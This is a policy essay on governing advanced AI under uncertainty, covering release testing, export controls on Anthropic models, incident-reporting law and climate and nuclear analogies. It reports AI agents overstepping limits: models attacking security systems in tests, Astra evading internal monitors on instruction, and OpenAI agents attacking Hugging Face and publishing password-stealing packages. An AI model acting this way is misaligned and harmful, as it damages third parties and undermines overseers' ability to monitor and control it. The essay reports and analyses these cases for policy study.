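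The evidence for releasing Astra was substantial but incomplete. OpenAI ran tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task. Astra's predecessor, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. However, a model that attempts an attack 3 percent of the time would still pass 100 such tests in a row about one time in 20 (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048), so a company that sees no attempts in 100 tests can't rule out a true rate that high. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to.

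In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level, but it assessed Astra against the 2025 thresholds before making that update. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, a model now needs a safety review before each new stage, and the company has held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its standards.

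### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump's order had disclaimed any licensing requirement, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a precautionary letter about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. They stayed offline for 18 days. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

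The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

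Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal authority for the order plausible but doubts that it covered the whole order. Export law clearly covers the transfer of a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, but ordinary users never receive the weights because the model runs on the company's own servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to such use.

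Critics also objected to the process. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce regularly sends private letters of this kind to block chip sales to China, but had never used one so broadly. The government published neither the order nor its reasons. According to S&P Global (2026), Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objected that officials had suspended whole models rather than a specific prohibited use. Members of Congress asked whether other developers would receive equivalent letters in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

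The order has a mixed record against the European Commission's six tests for precautionary measures. It was temporary, and officials lifted it once the safeguards had improved. But if Anthropic was right about other models, the government treated comparable products differently. The government also published no comparison of costs and benefits. An urgent threat can justify acting before a full assessment, but it is a much weaker reason for keeping the assessment secret afterwards.

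The order also changed what "voluntary" meant for other companies. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now face an implicit threat if they refuse such requests. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the arrangement as involuntary licensing. In September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but nobody outside the process knows what standard the model had to meet.

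American developers of the most capable models may therefore need the government's consent in practice, although no statute requires it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued that June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, based on outside assessments and with protection against favouritism. With a public standard and a right of appeal, the government could still act early, and developers could more easily challenge arbitrary decisions.

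### The dispute over evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described the "evidence dilemma" before the UN's scientific panel did. It warned against acting too late, but also against acting too early, because measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary or ineffective.

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in Science in July 2025, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors argue that scientific understanding should guide AI policy, and that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass laws that generate it. They propose that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

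Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned earlier that year, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that demands for evidence can be used to delay regulation. Tobacco companies called for more research while people kept smoking, and the fossil-fuel industry promoted doubt in the same way. The paper also argues that the available evidence is biased, because companies control much of the information about their own systems and researchers find it easier to document familiar, measurable harms than unprecedented ones. A high standard of proof therefore leads officials to systematically neglect some risks. The paper lists 15 regulatory goals for finding and studying risks.

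The two papers overlap a great deal, since both recommend that governments require more disclosure. They differ in emphasis on how much officials should do while evidence is missing. It is sensible to demand more evidence for a ban than for a duty to report accidents, but this works only if governments collect the evidence in the meantime. Otherwise, a company can defeat a stricter measure by not looking for the facts that would support it.

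### Whether regulators learn about incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which was an early test of incident reporting. OpenAI reported the attack to both the public and the EU's AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this disclosure was partly luck, because it was unclear whether the law required a report.

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for finished AI products, and "property" appears to mean physical objects, so it may exclude a break-in that damages only computer systems. The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind companies or courts, add serious cybersecurity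 breaches. The act may also exclude a model that a company uses only internally. The main model in the July incident was internal, although another model involved had just gone on sale. OpenAI did not report a separate incident in May, in which its agents flooded a public software library with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal passwords.

California's definition is narrower still. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so a company might have no duty to tell the state if a foreign government stole an advanced model. A broader category covers catastrophic harm, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The last category covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer has to judge whether it does.

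The quarterly summaries of internal risks do not fill this gap, because a developer has to summarise only the assessments it chooses to make. A company that investigates less has less to report, so it has an incentive to investigate less, and defenders of the Wingspread statement worried about the same incentive.

The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California require developers to report specific events even if no one is hurt, including the theft of model weights, a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, and a model getting around its developer's controls. Developers would also report near misses, and the state could compel testimony and add new categories of reportable events without new legislation. Records of near misses at nuclear plants made the Oak Ridge estimates of accident risk possible. The institute suggests that the EU follow the example of aviation, where people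 who report an incident receive some protection from penalties.

Some legislators would rather make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. A New Jersey bill would let the state seek damages and penalties when an AI system engages in criminal conduct. Bills in New York and Rhode Island could hold a developer liable no matter how careful it had been, provided no user or intermediary was at fault. Because damages depend on harm that has already happened, courts would not need to decide whether a forecast of catastrophe is correct. But liability also depends on disclosure, since victims cannot sue over an intrusion that only the developer knows about.

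## Where the climate and nuclear comparisons hold for AI and where they fail

Officials who write rules for AI often borrow from climate and nuclear policy, because few other fields have dealt with threats on this scale. A borrowed rule is likely to work only if AI shares the features that made the rule work in its original field.

### Seven features compared

| Feature | Climate change | Nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
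|---|---|---|---|---|
| How harm arises | Slow accumulation | Accident | Deliberate use or false alarm | Misuse, accident or growing dependence |
| Tested theory of the harm | Yes, though the amount of warming was uncertain | Yes for a plant's parts, less so for the whole | Yes for explosions, not for the chance of war | None for loss of control |
| Pace of change | Decades | Decades | Years | Months |
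| Warnings before the worst | Yes, but the oceans delay them | Near misses and smaller accidents | Near misses, but war could start within minutes | Some already, but a deceptive system might give none |
| Actors who matter | Nearly every country | About 30 countries with reactors | Nine countries | A few leading companies, with others months behind |
| Visibility | High | High | High for tests and launchers, low for warheads | Moderate for large data centres, low for models |
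| Cost of abstaining | High at first, then falling as clean energy gets cheaper | Depends on what replaces the reactors | Weakness against armed rivals | Unknown benefits, and perhaps the lead over rivals |

AI could do harm in each of the ways the older technologies do. A criminal could use it as a weapon, AI agents could escape control by accident, and harm could build up slowly. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that dependence on AI can become deeply embedded and hard to reverse before regulators act.

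The largest difference from climate change is that AI risk has no tested theory. Charney's group could use physics to calculate how much extra heat carbon dioxide would trap. AI researchers have "scaling laws", formulas that link a model's performance to the data and computing power used to train it. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, notes that these still predict performance reasonably well. But there is no formula for calculating from performance how likely people are to lose control of AI.

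Without such a theory, people disagree even about what the threat is. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one influential text from each of three camps. MIRI fears extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen fears stagnation and overregulation, and the Distributed AI Research Institute is concerned with the harm AI already does to marginalised communities. Three texts cannot represent everyone, but they show a kind of disagreement that governments did not have about the bomb after Hiroshima.

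AI looks more like CFCs than carbon dioxide because it has so few leading developers. But DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas an AI company that gave up superintelligence would have only less capable systems to sell. Makrehchi points out that AI also spreads more easily than nuclear technology, because anyone can cheaply copy a model once its weights are public.

### Whether waiting can still buy knowledge

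METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months.

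International agreements have taken far longer. The last column shows how many times the time horizon would double over the same period at the November rate.

| Agreement | Period | Years | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT limits on missile launchers | Start of talks in 1969 to signing in 1972 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Start of talks in 1958 to signing in 1963 | 5 | 16 |
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone theory in 1974 to signing in 1987 | 13 | 44 |
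| Paris Agreement | Climate convention in 1992 to adoption in 2015 | 23.5 | 78 |

These doublings are not a forecast, because 78 of them would turn a one-hour task into one longer than the age of the universe. Negotiators also did not spend most of those years drafting. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came eight weeks after Kennedy's speech, about half of one doubling period, once the two sides had set aside underground tests. Governments can move quickly when they have settled or dropped the hardest disputes.

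METR's measure may also exaggerate how fast AI is becoming useful or dangerous:

- **Unequal steps.** Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.
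- **Wide margins of error.** Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66.
- **Checkable tasks.** Most of the tests have answers that a computer can verify. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

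Internal company data suggest that models do much worse on real work than on tests. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths estimated from METR's tests are 33 to 41 times longer. But performance on real work is improving too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Even if useful capability doubled only once a year, it would have doubled 23 times in the period between the climate convention and the Paris Agreement.

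Progress may also be speeding up because AI now helps to build AI. After spending 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that easily checked tasks might overstate the gain and that progress in the earlier period might have been unusually slow. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

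Makrehchi suggests judging whether AI has broken with the pattern of earlier technologies by whether systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. Anthropic had not reached that point in October, since its staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the trend still worries many people because, if each model helps to build the next one sooner, developers have less time to check that each model is safe before it starts work on its successor.

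Whether officials still learn much by waiting depends on whether AI development pauses too. Climate scientists spent decades refining their estimate of a quantity that hardly changed in the meantime, but AI researchers study models that companies keep replacing. AI Impacts published its latest survey 21 months after researchers answered it, which is long enough for almost six doublings at the current rate. If officials wait a year for a study while development continues, the results will describe models that newer ones have far surpassed.

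If developers stop as well, the models stay the same while people study them. METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic took less time than one doubling, and OpenAI needed 27 days to strengthen its safeguards and release Astra. Short investigations with good access can therefore keep up with AI development. Some knowledge also stays useful longer than a test score. For example, a reliable method for detecting deception might work on several generations of models. But a brief pause cannot reveal harms that take years to appear.

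### What researchers have learned from the nuclear analogy

Hatz examined how researchers use nuclear history to think about AI. She searched academic databases, preprints and the web for works in English, and followed up their references. She kept 43 works that were mainly about AI governance or AI risk and drew explicitly on nuclear technology or policy. They cover the early years of nuclear technology, international strategy, treaties and institutions, and domestic safety rules.

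Her central finding is that the analogy can be useful even when governments could not copy the nuclear policy. Ideas such as deterrence help researchers describe rivalry over AI precisely. The 1946 plans show that governments have seriously considered giving up control of a powerful technology, which makes similarly radical proposals for AI easier to discuss.

In a 2022 study, Toby Ord found that Soviet spies had undermined the secrecy of the American bomb project. From this he concluded that AI developers should not postpone safety work until just before they build very powerful systems, because leaks would keep rivals close behind and leave little time for safety work at that stage. The works on domestic regulation are the most optimistic, and several recommend that AI developers, like nuclear operators, show in advance that risks stay below a set limit.

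The strongest argument against the nuclear analogy is that nuclear controls depend on a physical material. An inspector can weigh enriched uranium regardless of what its owner plans to do with it. AI is software, and the same model can help a doctor or an attacker. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments built the first bombs. Critics in the review add that AI changes faster than institutions can respond and that governments do not agree on the danger. Inspectors could track AI chips instead, but chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

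Hatz replies that discovering why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is a useful lesson. With this reply she answers the charge that the comparison is worthless, but concedes that governments cannot simply copy nuclear institutions. Her selection of works probably also favours the analogy, because she excluded those that discussed it without engaging closely enough with a nuclear case or theory. The Cold War also happened only once, so nobody can test which policies kept it from becoming a nuclear war.

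### How environmental and AI law treat uncertainty

In *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*, the legal scholar Claudia Amodio argues that European environmental law accepts uncertainty as a permanent feature of complex systems and a reason to act, while rules for digital technology tend to treat it as a temporary problem that more data and better engineering will solve.

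In 2020 the European Parliament called for a precautionary approach to AI. Amodio finds only one explicitly precautionary measure in the AI Act that followed, its ban on uses that pose an "unacceptable" risk. For other uses, the act sorts AI systems into levels of risk and requires checks on high-risk systems. These checks rely on technical standards that industry helps to write. Amodio objects that this approach suits known hazards better than unforeseen ones. A system that is harmless in one setting may become dangerous in another, but the act's risk-management duties cover only systems already classed as high-risk.

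*Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) views the same levels more favourably, as an attempt to reconcile precaution with proportionality. The act's computing threshold for general-purpose models supports this view. The threshold is precautionary in effect because it triggers duties even without evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

Environmental law is also weaker in practice than Amodio's contrast suggests. The climate convention's precautionary article did not stop global emissions from rising. A law that includes the precautionary principle may therefore protect people less than one that omits it but lets a regulator withdraw a product.

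### Acting before certainty

Delay made climate targets more expensive to meet, which suggests that governments should act before they are certain of a threat. This lesson applies to AI only if there is a realistic mechanism for the harm, waiting would make the harm larger or harder to undo, and the early measure would be affordable even if the threat turned out to be small.

AI meets these conditions in some cases. The clearest is publishing a powerful model's weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies. But a company can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This difference is a reason to demand stronger evidence of safety before a company publishes a model's weights than before it offers the same model as a service. People still dispute how much a particular model would help an attacker, and how much defenders and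 researchers would lose if its weights stayed private.

Dependence on AI meets the conditions less clearly. It could build up as carbon dioxide does, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly enough to correct many mistakes. A loss of control over superintelligence would be irreversible, but people dispute how realistic the mechanism is. That dispute matters more for deciding on a ban than for deciding on research and monitoring.

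### Counting the harm that a precaution does

The German and Japanese studies could estimate how many deaths the reactor closures caused because researchers knew which fuels replaced nuclear power or how much electricity prices rose. Anyone applying this lesson has to know what people will do instead and measure harm on both sides in comparable terms.

Officials can often compare a particular use of AI with its substitute. Before banning a diagnostic tool, for example, they can compare its errors with those of doctors working without it. A pause on the most capable systems is much harder to assess because those systems have two possible substitutes, and nobody has reliable figures for either. One is the AI that people already have, which would remain available. If it can provide most of the expected medical and economic benefits, a pause would sacrifice little. The other is a rival's AI.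 If a rival keeps developing its systems, a pause may give up the benefits without removing much of the danger.

If METR is right about how much progress has sped up, a year's pause at Anthropic would now forgo as much progress as a two-year pause would have before October 2025. It would also postpone the dangers that come with that progress. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how much safety researchers can learn in that year, and AI may speed up their work too.

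### Building measurement and enforcement early

Governments could ban atmospheric nuclear tests because they could already detect them. To use this lesson, governments need something measurable that tracks the danger, outsiders who can measure it, and an authority that can act on the result. They do not have to agree on the probability of catastrophe, so this is the easiest of the three lessons to apply to AI.

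So far AI meets these conditions only in part. Anthropic has defined a threshold at which its AI doubles the pace of research progress. Rodriguez reports that, by then, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor all of its AI development. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached that point. METR's central estimates imply that AI had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate by October, just below the threshold, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the true figure could be above or below it.

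Outsiders also have little power to check AI companies. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that outside evaluators' access still depends on company policy. Anthropic is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, but critics doubt that an evaluator can effectively check a company whose cooperation it needs. OpenAI thinks the law should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is accelerating its own development.

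Researchers still disagree about whether test scores indicate how dangerous an AI system is and whether computing power will remain a useful proxy for capability. They could resolve more of this disagreement if they could see the evidence. Harold Lewis's group could check Rasmussen's reactor study because the NRC had published it, but outside experts cannot yet check METR's estimate in the same way.
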